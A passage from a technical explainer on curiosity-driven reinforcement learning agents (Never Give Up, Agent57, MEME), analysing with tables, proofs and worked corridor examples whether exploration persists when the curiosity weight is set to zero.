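| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 19,094 ± 12,628 | 2,300 ± 668 | 0 | 4,753 |

The good result in *Pong* and the bad ones in *Ice Hockey*, *Surround* and *Robotank* were almost the same a second time, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The *Breakout* score rose from 559 to 626, still well below the baseline. In *Pitfall!* and *Montezuma's Revenge*, scores vary so much that the two curiosity settings could easily swap order in another set of three runs. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the second average for the exploitative setting is higher than the first paper's score for the curious one.

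### The novelty signal stays on during the test

When $\beta$ is set to zero, the network still receives the latest novelty bonus as an input. The bonus for entering a room depends on where the agent has already been in the current game, which a single screen does not show, so a curious policy could hardly predict its own rewards without some record of the past. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues therefore give the network both this input and a recurrent memory, which carries information forward from earlier steps.

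This input could be harmless or even useful to the zero-weight policy, whose own reward does not depend on novelty. Suppose a high reading usually means that the agent has just entered a part of the map it has not yet searched in this game, and that such places tend to hold treasure. Following novelty would then be a good way to score points. It would look more like a habit if the agent kept following novelty in a level where the new rooms were all empty and the points lay behind it.

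DI-engine, an open-source library of reinforcement learning programs, includes a version of the agent that leaves out the previous intrinsic reward, which a note in the code marks as something to add later. In DI-engine's *Source code for ding.model.template.ngu*, the network's inputs are the current observation, the previous action, the previous extrinsic reward and the position of $\beta$ in the list. During training, DI-engine's *Source code for ding.policy.ngu* draws a new position at random for each game. For tests, it always uses the first position, where the weight is approximately zero, and takes the highest-valued action.

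The two designs suggest training one agent with the novelty input and another without it, then measuring how much each explores at $\beta = 0$. This avoids feeding a constant into a network that never trained with one. If the agent without the input explored less, that would suggest that the input contributes to exploration. If both explored equally, the agent without the input might still have a sense of novelty, because it could use its recurrent memory to learn from the screens alone to tell new rooms from old ones.

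### Interference and habit

In *Surround*, *Ice Hockey* and *Robotank*, the zero-weight policy did slightly worse than the curious one, and both did far worse than an agent trained only on points. On a quick look at the table, these games seem to be clear cases of persistence, where the agent still plays as badly with the weight at zero as it does with curiosity on.

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues have another explanation. In some games, the best policy for points and the best policy for novelty are nearly opposite, and one network has to represent both. Training that improves the values for one policy changes weights that the other also uses, so the two interfere. In their later Agent57 paper, they add that Never Give Up can fail to learn some of its 32 value functions even in simple environments. This is most likely when the two rewards differ greatly in size or frequency, or when one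 is much noisier.

*Surround* is a plausible example. Each player steers a line that grows longer and tries to make the other crash. Trapping the opponent earns a point and resets the board, while staying alive without trapping anyone fills the board with new patterns. The Agent57 paper gives this as a reason why curious and task-focused play conflict. Elsewhere it conjectures that the curious policy loses points on purpose to restart the game and see more variety. The first explanation implies long rounds and the second short ones, but either would put the curious policy in conflict with the one meant to score points.

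The zero-weight policy's score in *Surround* is better explained by a failure to learn than by habits inherited from the curious policy. Random play scores −10.0 and the zero-weight policy scores −9.6, so there is little sign that it learned anything. A policy that had inherited the curious policy's habits should score about the same as the curious policy, which gets −7.3. In *Robotank*, the zero-weight policy is also further from the baseline than the curious policy, and the gap is wider. Agent57, which estimates the two rewards with separate networks, plays *Surround* almost perfectly.

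*Ice Hockey* is the best candidate for a game where exploration persisted as a habit. The zero-weight policy scores −4.1, much better than the −11.2 of random play, so it has learned something, but it still fails to outscore its opponent. Videos published with the Agent57 paper show exploratory policies moving around the rink to find new configurations instead of trying to score goals. A zero-weight policy that had picked up this behavior might well score around −4.1, but so might one that had learned to defend and not to attack. The paper describes the single network as unable to learn both policies at once, which leaves open what the zero-weight policy was doing instead.

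Interference and habit can also overlap. Suppose that, in some position, trapping the opponent is worth 1.0 to the zero-weight policy and roaming is worth 0.9, because roaming only delays the point. To the curious policy, trapping is worth 5 and roaming 8. If the network separates the two policies imperfectly and adds 4% of the curious policy's 3-point preference for roaming to the zero-weight estimates, roaming rises by 0.12 to 1.02, and the agent roams. The cause is interference, but the behavior is a preference for novelty that continues at $\beta = 0$, which counts as persistence. Random errors of the same size would sometimes favor roaming and sometimes trapping. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter would have to check whether the zero-weight policy's mistakes lean toward unfamiliar states, which final scores can't show.

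A shortfall at zero weight is not necessarily leftover curiosity. In *Breakout*, the zero-weight policy recovers 38% of the lost points, and 62% remain missing. But Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also trained a version of the agent with a single policy that was always curious, and it scored 864, the highest score the game allows. Curiosity therefore does not have to lower the score in *Breakout*. The curious policy's 387.6 must be low for some other reason, and the most obvious difference is that it shares a network with 31 other policies. The zero-weight policy shares the same network, so the same problem could account for much or all of its missing 280 points.

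In another experiment, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues trained the agent without any extrinsic reward, and it still scored 383 on *Breakout*, more than twelve times the human score. Every brick that disappears changes the screen, and losing the ball eventually ends the game, so an agent seeking new screens has reason to keep hitting the ball. The curious policy in the full family, which was also trained on extrinsic reward, scored almost the same, 387.6. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, agents trained on curiosity alone also learned to play several Atari games. How well an agent plays therefore doesn't prove whether it is pursuing the score or novelty.

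The zero-weight policy may well owe both its skills in *Pitfall!* and its trouble in *Surround* to the network it shares with the other policies. The 32 policies share both their experience and their network, and Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tried to find out which matters more by changing how much each policy trained on games that the others had played. They attribute more of the benefit to the shared weights than to the shared data. Giving the zero-weight policy a completely separate network would therefore protect it from interference, but it could also lose the skills that made curiosity useful, even if it still trained on the curious policies' games.

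Agent57 instead divides the network between the two rewards and keeps all 32 policies together. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes the main purpose as preventing the training signals for points and novelty from interfering with each other.

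## Agent57: separate networks for task reward and curiosity

Agent57 keeps Never Give Up's curiosity bonus and its family of 32 policies, but it estimates points and novelty with two separate networks that share no weights. In *Surround*, Never Give Up's single network plays about as badly as a random player when the curiosity weight $\beta$ is zero, while a version with two networks scores 9.77 out of 10. Separating the reward sources clearly helps the agent play for points. It is less clear how much curiosity is left at $\beta = 0$, partly because Agent57's published scores come from whichever policy was scoring best at the time, and in one game that policy had a high curiosity weight.

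### Two networks, one target policy

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues write the action value as

$$Q(x,a,j) = Q_e(x,a,j) + \beta_j\, Q_i(x,a,j)$$

where $j$ is a policy's position in the family, from 0 for the zero-weight policy to 31 for the most curious one, and $\beta_j$ is its curiosity weight. Both networks have the same architecture and receive $j$ as an input. They train on the same stored stretches of play, $Q_e$ on the points and $Q_i$ on the bonus.

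The networks also have the same target policy (the policy whose future rewards they estimate), which is the greedy policy of the sum.

The split is meant to prevent the interference seen in Never Give Up's single network. Each network can adapt to the size and variability of its own reward, and so can the optimizer, Adam, which scales down a weight's updates when that weight's recent gradients have been large. In a shared network, large gradients from novelty could shrink the updates that teach the network about points.

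At $\beta_j = 0$ the second term vanishes, so deleting the intrinsic network would not change how the zero-weight policy plays. Unlike Never Give Up's design, the formula also lets an engineer drop the curiosity term from a curious policy, by leaving $j$ at 31 and setting only the multiplier to zero. The published scores don't test this, because they all come from policies that act on the full sum.

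### Why the split changes nothing in principle

In an appendix, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues prove that the two estimates add up to the same values that a single estimate would reach. The proof uses value iteration, a method that finds exact action values by updating every state and action over and over. Each pass takes the greedy policy $\pi_k$ for the current estimates $Q_k$ and computes

$$Q_{k+1} = r + \gamma P^{\pi_k} Q_k$$

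where $P^{\pi_k} Q_k$ is the average value of the next state and action if the agent follows $\pi_k$. Repeated passes converge to the optimal values from any starting point.

In the split version, $\pi_k$ is the greedy policy for the sum $Q^e_k + \beta Q^i_k$, and each part has its own update:

$$Q^e_{k+1} = r_e + \gamma P^{\pi_k} Q^e_k, \qquad Q^i_{k+1} = r_i + \gamma P^{\pi_k} Q^i_k$$

Multiplying the second equation by $\beta$ and adding it to the first gives

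$$Q^e_{k+1} + \beta Q^i_{k+1} = (r_e + \beta r_i) + \gamma P^{\pi_k}\left(Q^e_k + \beta Q^i_k\right)$$

The sum $Q_e + \beta Q_i$ follows the ordinary update for the mixed reward $r_e + \beta r_i$, so it converges to the optimal values for that reward. The two updates combine because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and because both use the same policy and discount factor. If $Q_e$ followed its own greedy policy instead, the updates would contain different averages and would not combine. The random network distillation agent uses different discount factors for its two value heads, so its summed value does not match any single mixed reward in this way.

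With exact values, then, splitting the critic would not change the agent's behavior. The curious policies would explore just as much, and at $\beta = 0$ either design would play the policy that scores the most points. If the split improves the zero-weight policy in practice, it must be by reducing errors in what the networks learn. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* adds that the convergence guarantee applies to the tabular case, where each state-action pair has its own entry, and does not generally hold for neural networks.

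Agent57 also departs from the proof in how it adds the two values. Its networks learn squashed values, roughly $\sqrt{z+1} - 1$ for a positive return of $z$, because large numbers are hard for a network to fit. One version of the proof covers squashed values, but it undoes the squashing before adding, while the agent adds the squashed values directly. Suppose one action leads to 99 points and no novelty, and another to 80 points and 24 units of novelty. At $\beta = 0.3$ the true totals are 99 and 87.2, so the first action is better. The squashed totals are 9 and $8 + 0.3 \times 4 = 9.2$, so the agent takes the second. Novelty can therefore affect a curious policy's choices more than the value of $\beta$ suggests.

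In tests on ten games, the two ways of adding showed no apparent difference in performance. The choice cannot affect the zero-weight policy, because a weight of zero removes the curiosity value from the sum and squashing does not change which action has the highest value.

### The random coin

A small experiment called "random coin" demonstrates the split most clearly. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues put the agent and a coin on random squares of an empty 15-by-15 room. An episode ends after 200 steps or when the agent steps on the coin, which earns a reward of 1. The average return is therefore the share of episodes in which the agent gets the coin. They trained Never Give Up for 150 million frames, with one network and with two, varying the largest $\beta$ in the family.

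The best policy for points takes the shortest path to the coin, while the best policy for points plus novelty visits as many other squares as it can and avoids the coin, because collecting it ends the episode. A single network should in principle be able to learn both, but its zero-weight policy became worse at collecting the coin as the largest $\beta$ increased. This happened even though the reward for that policy did not change. With separate networks, the zero-weight policy was much more robust.

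A rough calculation shows why this is hard for one network. Suppose every new square gives a bonus of 1, and $\beta = 0.3$. A curious policy that reaches a new square at each of 200 steps collects a return of about 26 at a discount factor of 0.99. For the zero-weight policy, at a discount factor of 0.997, a step toward the coin is worth only about 0.006 more than a step away from it, since stepping away delays reaching the coin by two moves. So the network has to produce values around 26 for one policy and resolve a difference of 0.006 for another. Squashing reduces the ratio between these two numbers from over 4,000 to about 2,000. An extrinsic network never has to produce a value above 1.

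Errors in the extrinsic network should also do less harm. If a single network mixes some of the curious policy's values into the zero-weight estimates, it biases them toward avoiding the coin. In the extrinsic network, the curious policy's value for stepping on the coin is still 1, and its values for other moves are close to zero if it goes on avoiding the coin. Mixing some of these values into the zero-weight estimates would bias them toward taking the coin when it is within reach.

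The returns do not show whether the failing policy was touring the room, as the curious policy does, or moving aimlessly. A random walk would still hit the coin in some episodes, so a return well below a random walk's would suggest that the policy was avoiding the coin, which would be a form of persistence. Counting the squares it visited would give more direct evidence.

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues note that the effect would not occur if the episode continued after the agent took the coin. Both policies could then start by collecting it as quickly as possible. A large $\beta$ alone would therefore not cause the failure, because the two rewards must also conflict.

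But that remark is about the score. Once a zero-weight policy had taken the coin in such a room, no reward would remain, and every action would have a true value of zero. Even slight leftover curiosity in its value estimates could then determine where it went. It might explore the whole room in every episode and still get a perfect score.

### Separate networks on Atari

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues ran several partial versions of Agent57 on ten difficult games. The versions differ in whether they have separate networks and whether they have a bandit, an algorithm that chooses which of the 32 policies plays each game. They also differ in the length of the stored stretches of play that the networks train on. Longer stretches help a network connect an action with consequences that come much later. These are the average scores for eight of the games:

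| Game | Separate networks, no bandit | Single network, with bandit | Agent57, 80-step stretches | Agent57, 160-step stretches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Surround* | 9.77 | −7.57 | 9.60 | 9.50 |
| *Pong* | 21.0 | 20.6 | 21.0 | 20.7 |
| *Venture* | 3,249 | 2,228 | 2,577 | 2,624 |
| *Pitfall!* | 15,195 | 2,980 | 16,403 | 18,756 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 11,540 | 7,620 | 7,967 | 9,352 |
| *Private Eye* | 63,953 | 43,823 | 80,582 | 79,716 |
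| *Solaris* | 44,771 | 43,964 | 17,254 | 44,200 |
| *Skiing* | −19,818 | −4,052 | −4,279 | −4,203 |

The first column is the most useful for judging the switch because its scores very probably come from the zero-weight policy. The Agent57 paper does not give $\beta$ for this run, but Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues used $\beta = 0$ for the main scores reported in the Never Give Up paper, and this version has no bandit that could choose a different policy. The *Skiing* score is also consistent with this, since −19,818 is worse than a random player's −17,098, while all the versions with a bandit, which can switch to a policy with a longer horizon, score above −4,300.

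The length of the stretches in that run is harder to establish. In the published version of the paper, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues describe Agent57 as Never Give Up plus the bandit, separate networks and a "long trace", meaning 160-step stretches. A version described only as having separate networks should therefore use Never Give Up's usual 80 steps. But it may well have trained on 160-step stretches, because it scores 44,771 on *Solaris* without the bandit, while Agent57 drops from 44,200 to 17,254 on that game when its stretches are only 80 steps long. In that case, a comparison with the original Never Give Up would involve two changes, the separate networks and the longer stretches.

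On *Surround*, Agent57 scores about the same with short stretches (9.60) as with long ones (9.50). The single network still scores only −7.57 with a bandit added. The remaining difference is the separation of the networks, so that almost certainly raised the score.

The bandit result also helps explain how the single network fails at *Surround*. The bandit could choose any of the 32 policies and favors those that score more points, so it should have found a good one if there was one. The score of −7.57 suggests that none of them played well. That is more consistent with a general failure to learn the game than with exploratory behavior carrying over into an otherwise competent zero-weight policy.

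Removing the separate networks from Agent57 lowers its performance by more than 20%, according to Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues. They scale each game's score so that a random player gets 0% and a human gets 100%, cap it at 100%, and average over the ten games. Recalculating this measure from the average scores gives a slightly smaller drop of about 18.5 percentage points. *Surround* accounts for nearly half of it (8.5 points), *Pitfall!* for 5.2 and *Private Eye* for 3.7. Both versions use the bandit, so the drop measures how much the separation helps the best available policy, which may not be the one with zero curiosity weight.

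*Surround* is a poor test of whether curiosity can be switched off. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues published videos of an exploratory and an exploitative policy playing it, and they report that with Agent57 both score above the human baseline. Curiosity evidently does not lower the agent's score much in this game, so good play at $\beta = 0$ is no evidence that a conflicting drive has gone.

*Ice Hockey* is a better test because the exploratory policy roams the rink instead of trying to score. In the videos, Agent57's exploitative policy gets a very different score. These videos are the paper's closest thing to a direct comparison of exploration at high and low curiosity weights, but they show only example games, with no measure of how much of the rink each policy covers.

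Agent57 averages 63.6 in *Ice Hockey*, far better than the single network's −3.2 but 23 goals short of the 86.6 scored by the baseline trained without curiosity. Curiosity and the baseline's extra practice at scoring could each account for some of the shortfall.

The agent still succeeds in *Pitfall!* with separate networks. An agent trained without curiosity scores about zero there, while the zero-weight policy with separate networks scores 15,195, almost the same as with one network. So a policy can gain skills that come from curiosity even if its network never learns to predict novelty. The result is less clear in *Private Eye*, where the average score is 63,953 with separate networks and 100,314 with one. The split could lose some useful skills, but individual runs with separate networks varied by about 26,000 points, and there were probably only three of them.

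### The bandit chooses the policy for the headline scores

Agent57 was the first agent to outscore the human baseline on all 57 games. Those scores do not show what happens at $\beta = 0$, because the bandit picks the policy in both training and evaluation.

A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly among several options and learns from the results which one pays best. In Agent57 the options are the 32 policies, and the payoff is the number of points in a whole game, with no discounting and no bonus. Before each game, the bandit usually picks the policy with the highest

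$$\hat\mu(j) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(j)}}$$

where $\hat\mu(j)$ is policy $j$'s average score over a window of recent games and $N(j)$ is the number of those games that it played. The second term favors policies that the bandit has not tried much lately. The window is limited because the policies keep changing as they train.

A separate program, the evaluator, produces the published scores using its own bandit. It alternates between five games that train this bandit and five games played with the policy that currently has the best average, and it reports scores only from the second group.

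In *Hero*, the evaluator generally chose a high curiosity weight $\beta$ and a short horizon throughout training, so Agent57's score of 114,736 in that game mostly reflects a policy that was still using its curiosity reward. In *Gravitar*, *Crazy Climber*, *Beam Rider* and *James Bond*, the agent first used exploratory policies and later moved to more exploitative ones with longer horizons. The network still contained the exploratory policies after this shift, but the bandit had stopped choosing them because others scored better.

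Choosing policies by score can also hide cases where setting the curiosity weight to zero fails to stop exploration. Suppose the zero-weight policy in some game still wandered into side rooms and lost points as a result. The bandit would select a higher-scoring policy instead, perhaps one with a small curiosity weight and a more suitable horizon, and the published score would not reflect the lost points.

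The bandit also affects how much practice each policy gets. When they announced Agent57, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues explained that much of the experience from Never Give Up's exploratory policies becomes wasteful once the agent has explored everything relevant in a game. Agent57 can use better policies for those training games instead. But in a game like *Hero*, the zero-weight policy may be the one that gets less practice. Half the time, the programs that play the training games pick a policy at random instead of using the bandit's preference, which guarantees each policy only about one game in 64, compared with one in 32 under Never Give Up's equal shares. If the zero-weight policy then played badly in a test on *Hero*, lack of practice would be an obvious explanation.

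No one appears to have published a rerun of Agent57 with the evaluator fixed at $\beta = 0$. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* introduces a successor to Agent57 and compares the successor with the scores from the original Agent57 paper.

Such a test would require little more than fixing $j$ at 0 in a trained agent, but the discount factors would make the result hard to interpret. Agent57's only policy with a curiosity weight of exactly zero has a discount factor of 0.9999, a horizon of about 10,000 steps. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues found that a never-curious agent with that discount factor became very unstable across the full set of games. A low score at $j = 0$ might therefore have nothing to do with curiosity. Testing the next policy, $j = 1$, would be a useful check. By the paper's formulas, its curiosity weight is about 0.00003 and its discount factor is almost exactly 0.997, the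 value used by the never-curious baseline. If $j = 0$ did badly and $j = 1$ did well, the horizon would probably be the cause.

### How curiosity can still reach the zero-weight policy

Because the networks are separate, $Q_e$ does not train on the bonus, and errors in predicting novelty do not change its weights. Curiosity can still influence $Q_e$ in two other ways.

One way curious play can still affect the zero-weight policy is through the extrinsic network, which all 32 policies share. A stored stretch of play updates only the values for the policy that played it, so the zero-weight policy does not train directly on games played by the curious policies. But updates for those policies change the same weights, and what the network learns for one value of $j$ can carry over to another. This must be a large part of how the agent succeeds at *Pitfall!*.

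Habits could carry over the same way. Suppose there is a side room on the way to some treasure, and the curious policies nearly always enter it before continuing. The extrinsic network then learns from thousands of games that points follow a visit to the room. It has little data on agents that walk straight past, so it may underestimate the value of doing so. If both estimates carry over to $j = 0$, the zero-weight policy will enter the room too. It would do so because of the inaccurate estimate of extrinsic reward, not because the room is novel, so deleting the intrinsic network would not change its route.

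The zero-weight policy should eventually correct the mistake through its own games, but only if it sometimes walks past the room. A greedy policy that always goes in would learn about walking past mainly from the random actions that the training programs mix in. The correction would take longer if the bandit gave the policy fewer games.

The other route is the novelty signal. Like Never Give Up, Agent57 still receives the previous step's intrinsic reward as an input when $\beta = 0$, and the extrinsic network could use it as a clue to where points are. Curiosity cannot carry over from one game to the next through the agent's short-term memory, because the program resets that memory to zero at the start of each game.

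In the Never Give Up paper, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues had suggested a different remedy for interference, giving the policies separate representations. A separate extrinsic network for the zero-weight policy would prevent the habit in the side-room example, unless the policy trained on the curious policies' games too, but it would probably also prevent the agent's success in *Pitfall!*.

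## A worked example: what the task values say once the curiosity term is gone

No published score shows how Agent57 plays when the curiosity term is dropped from a curious policy, but a two-cell corridor is small enough to work out by hand. Without the term, the agent takes a coin right next to it, but from one cell further back its extrinsic values don't indicate which way to move.

### The corridor

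Cell A is next to cell B, and B is next to a coin. The agent can move left or right. Moving right from B takes the coin, which gives an extrinsic reward of 1 and ends the episode. Moving left from B leads to A, and moving left from A leaves the agent in A. Every step that does not end the episode gives an intrinsic reward of 1, as a stand-in for novelty. The curiosity weight $\beta$ is 0.3 and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

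Taking the coin from B is worth 1. Avoiding it forever is worth

$$0.3 + 0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.9^2 \times 0.3 + \dots = \frac{0.3}{1 - 0.9} = 3,$$

so the curious policy avoids it. The same holds for any $\beta$ above 0.1. Below 0.1, the curious policy walks straight to the coin.

A constant bonus is a crude assumption, since two cells would not stay novel for long. But Never Give Up's bonus never falls below about 0.32 per step, and its most curious policy has a discount factor of 0.99. Collecting that minimum forever would be worth more than 9, so that policy would avoid the coin too.

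Moving right from B has an extrinsic value of 1. Any other move has an extrinsic value of 0, because the agent then follows the curious policy, which never touches the coin. The last column gives the values for a policy trained with $\beta = 0$.

| Move | Intrinsic value, curious policy | Sum at $\beta = 0.3$ | Extrinsic value, curious policy | Extrinsic value, zero-weight policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
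| Right from B (takes the coin) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Left from B | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Right from A | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Left from A | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0.81 |

As soon as the curiosity term is dropped, the agent in B takes the coin (1 against 0) instead of turning away from it (3 against 1). In A, both moves have an extrinsic value of 0, so the result depends on how the program breaks ties. If it picks at random, the agent leaves A after two steps on average and then takes the coin. If it always picks the first action on its list, and that action is "left", the agent stays in A. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues evaluate Agent57 with 1% random actions, which would get a stuck agent out of A about once every 200 steps.

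In A, the zero-weight policy's values are 0.9 for right and 0.81 for left, so it walks to the coin. Selecting this policy therefore leads to different behavior here than dropping the curiosity term from the curious policy, even though every number in the table is exact. The curious policy's extrinsic values are a poor guide to reaching the coin because they are calculated for an agent that turns away once it gets there.

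### A tie that barely breaks

A real agent would probably not face an exact tie. Agent57's settings include a "target $\epsilon$" of 0.01, which presumably means that its values describe a policy with 1% random actions. Half of the random actions in the corridor go right, so a curious agent in B would take the coin by accident 0.5% of the time. Because of that risk, left becomes the greedy action in A for the curious policy. The extrinsic values of the two cells are then

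$$V_B = 0.005 + 0.995 \times 0.9\, V_A, \qquad V_A = 0.9\,(0.995\, V_A + 0.005\, V_B),$$

which gives $V_B \approx 0.0052$ and $V_A \approx 0.0002$. Discounting by one step, moving right from A is worth 0.0047 and moving left 0.0002. The tie breaks in the correct direction, but only by about 0.0045, a twentieth of the zero-weight policy's margin of 0.09. If the agent had the 18 actions of an Atari controller and only one of them moved right, the margin would be about 0.0005.

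*Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) calls the difference in value between the best action and the second best the "action gap". In its example, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to eat cake, which is pleasant now but may leave the agent in a bad state permanently. Abstaining is better by a tiny amount, and an error of that size in the agent's value estimates is enough to make it eat the cake every time.

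It is hard to say whether a trained network would get the 0.0045 gap right. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports an average gap of about 0.04 in the game *Seaquest*, where the average state value was about 15, and warns that small amounts of noise can reorder the actions. That gap is about 0.3% of the state value, smaller than the corridor's gap, which is 0.5% of the coin's value. So small gaps are normal, and we can't assume that a network will resolve them or that it will fail to.

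Bellemare and colleagues propose a way to widen the gap. If an action leaves the agent where it was, their method values that action as if the agent will keep repeating it. For the zero-weight policy, moving left from A would then be worth 0 instead of 0.81, and the gap would grow from 0.09 to 0.9. The method would do almost nothing for the curious policy, because moving right is worth so little under that policy.

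More random play during training would not fix this either. Some of Agent57's training programs act at random up to 40% of the time, so its stored games would contain plenty of coins. But the learning algorithm corrects for the difference between the policy that played and the target policy, and the target policy still avoids the coin. Sharing a network with other policies might help. If 5% of the zero-weight policy's preference for going right carried over to the curious policy's extrinsic values, it would add 0.0045 and double the gap.

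### One step of policy improvement

The corridor is an instance of a general result. Call the curious policy $\pi$, its extrinsic action values $Q_e^\pi$, and its expected extrinsic return from a state $V_e^\pi$. Dropping the curiosity term produces a new policy

$$\pi'(x) = \arg\max_a Q_e^\pi(x, a).$$

This is one step of policy improvement, a basic operation in reinforcement learning. Richard Bellman's policy improvement theorem guarantees that

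$$V_e^{\pi'}(x) \ge V_e^{\pi}(x) \quad \text{for every state } x.$$

By definition, $\pi'$ picks the action with the highest $Q_e^\pi$, so following $\pi'$ for one action and then returning to $\pi$ gives an expected extrinsic return at least as high as following $\pi$ throughout. The same argument applies to each later action, so following $\pi'$ throughout also does at least as well as $\pi$. If the values are exact, dropping the curiosity term therefore never lowers the expected extrinsic return.

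But the theorem compares the new policy only with the curious one, not with the best policy for the task. The curious policy earns nothing in the corridor, so an agent that stays in A forever and also earns nothing still satisfies the theorem.

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) presents a transfer method based on this kind of improvement. The agent stores separate predictions for each ingredient of the reward, so when the weights on the ingredients change, it can compute an old policy's values for the new task without relearning them. If the ingredients are points and novelty, dropping the curiosity term means changing the weights from (1, 0.3) to (1, 0). Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also note the connection to this work.

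With exact values, the new policy can fall short of the best one by at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the change in weights, times the length of the largest reward vector, which is 1 here. In the corridor, that limit is $2 \times 0.3 / 0.1 = 6$, which is too loose to be useful because the coin is worth only 1. The limit falls below 1 only if $\beta$ is under 0.05, and at that weight the curious policy takes the coin anyway. If the values are off by up to $e$, the guarantee is weaker still, and the new policy can do worse than the old one by as much as $2e/(1-\gamma)$, which is $20e$ at a discount factor of 0.9 and about $667e$ at 0.997.

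Barreto and colleagues also let the agent use several old policies at once by taking the action with the highest value under any of them. This would solve the problem in A as long as one of the policies takes the coin, because that policy's value of 0.9 for moving right would be higher than all the zeros. Agent57 already has 32 policies on which this could be tried, but they use different discount factors, so the guarantee would not apply directly.

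### Longer corridors

Suppose the corridor has four cells, numbered by their distance from the coin. The engineer drops the curiosity term, computes the extrinsic values of the resulting policy, makes the agent greedy with respect to those values, and repeats. In a tie, the agent keeps going left, as the curious policy would with a few random actions mixed in. The table gives the extrinsic value of moving right in each round.

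| Round | Cell 4 | Cell 3 | Cell 2 | Cell 1 (next to the coin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (term dropped) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Each round extends the correct behavior by one cell. After $k$ rounds, the agent goes right in the $k$ cells nearest the coin, so cell $k$ is worth $0.9^{k-1}$. The value of moving right from cell $k+1$ then rises from 0 to $0.9^k$, while moving left is still worth 0. A corridor of 100 cells would need 100 rounds, and dropping the curiosity term provides only the first. The later rounds require more training to produce new value estimates.

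This is close to a worst case, because the curious policy avoids the coin so reliably. If the agent broke ties at random, it would sometimes reach the coin from anywhere in the corridor. The values in the second round would then rise steadily toward the coin, and two rounds would be enough for a corridor of any length.

An agent can often do well by acting greedily on the values of a policy that chooses every action at random. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, computed exact values for 155 deterministic environments, including 67 based on Atari games, with episodes of at most 200 steps. In about two-thirds of them, acting this way was optimal. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) repeated the analysis on versions where the game sometimes replays the agent's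 previous action. The same method came within 5% of the best return in more than half of those environments.

The two-cell corridor fits this pattern. For a policy that moves at random, going right from A is worth 0.71 and going left is worth 0.58. This gap of 0.13 is about 29 times the curious policy's gap and is also larger than the zero-weight policy's. An engineer who wanted the agent to find the coin would do better with the random policy's values.

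Dropping the curiosity term should therefore work better when the curious policy collects points as it explores. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, keys open doors to new rooms, so a curious policy should learn to pick them up, and its extrinsic values probably favor actions that lead to a key even from some distance. In games where scoring cuts exploration short, the extrinsic values may help choose an action only at the last step before scoring.

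*Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar dependence in a 15-by-15 grid with a reward in one corner and noisy penalties along two walls. The agent learned from a fixed record of another policy's moves. When that policy moved at random 80% of the time and otherwise headed for the reward, one step of improvement often did better than several. When it headed away from the reward instead, several steps did much better than one. The paper gives two reasons: the second policy collected more data on the noisy squares, and the reward's influence spread less far through its values, which is the effect the corridor isolates.

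Extra rounds of improvement can also make the results worse. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that one round beat repeated rounds on much of a standard benchmark of simulated robot control, because each further round built on errors in the value estimates. Their data was fixed, though, and an agent that keeps playing may be able to correct such errors.

### A coin in one of four boxes

Exploration can also continue at $\beta = 0$ because it is the right thing to do. Suppose that a coin worth 1 lies in one of four closed boxes, with equal chances. Opening a box takes one step, and finding the coin ends the episode. An agent that remembers which boxes it has opened and works through the rest can expect

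$$\frac{1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729}{4} \approx 0.86$$

in extrinsic reward alone. Choosing a box at random every time, including boxes it has already opened, is worth 0.77. The zero-weight policy should therefore search systematically, and so should a never-curious baseline.

The agent should also keep searching without the curiosity term even if the curious policy avoids the boxes to keep the episode going. Under that policy's extrinsic values, opening a first box is worth 0.25, the chance that it holds the coin. If it is empty, opening the next is worth 0.33, then 0.5, then 1, while an opened box is always worth 0. Without the curiosity term, an agent that used to avoid the boxes would therefore open them one after another, which could look to an observer like curiosity switching on. But if reaching each new box took two steps instead of one, the values would again give the agent no direction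 after the first box.

### Three causes of persistence

An agent that still explores at $\beta = 0$ may do so because exploring increases its task reward, as it does with the boxes. If so, the agent doesn't need fixing, and it should stop searching once it can see which box holds the coin.

Interference in shared weights is a different problem, because the zero-weight policy would choose the right actions if its values were exact. Its mistakes should grow with the curiosity weights of the other policies, as in the random coin experiment, and separate networks should reduce them.

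The remaining cause is that the task values don't help the agent choose an action, as in cell A. This can happen even with perfect estimates and completely separate networks, so separating the rewards more cleanly would not fix it. It mainly affects agents whose curiosity term has been dropped, which should play competently near a reward but wander or get stuck farther away. A simple check is to run the zero-weight policy from the same starting point. If that policy heads straight for the coin while the agent with the dropped term wanders, the wandering most likely comes from extrinsic values that still reflect a curious agent's future behavior.

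## MEME: separate heads, one loss and a distilled policy

MEME, DeepMind's 2022 successor to Agent57, still has one value head for points and one for novelty. But zeroing the novelty head in a trained agent doesn't change how it plays, because the agent picks its actions from a separate policy head that imitates the greedy policy. An engineer can still set the curiosity weight to zero by selecting the policy trained with $\beta = 0$.

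DeepMind built MEME to learn faster than Agent57. According to *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, MEME passed the human benchmark on all 57 games within 390 million frames, while Agent57 needed 78 billion. At 60 frames per second, that is about 75 days of play for MEME and more than 41 years for Agent57. MEME keeps Never Give Up's bonus and Agent57's bandit, but it has 16 policies instead of 32, with curiosity weights from 0 to 0.1.

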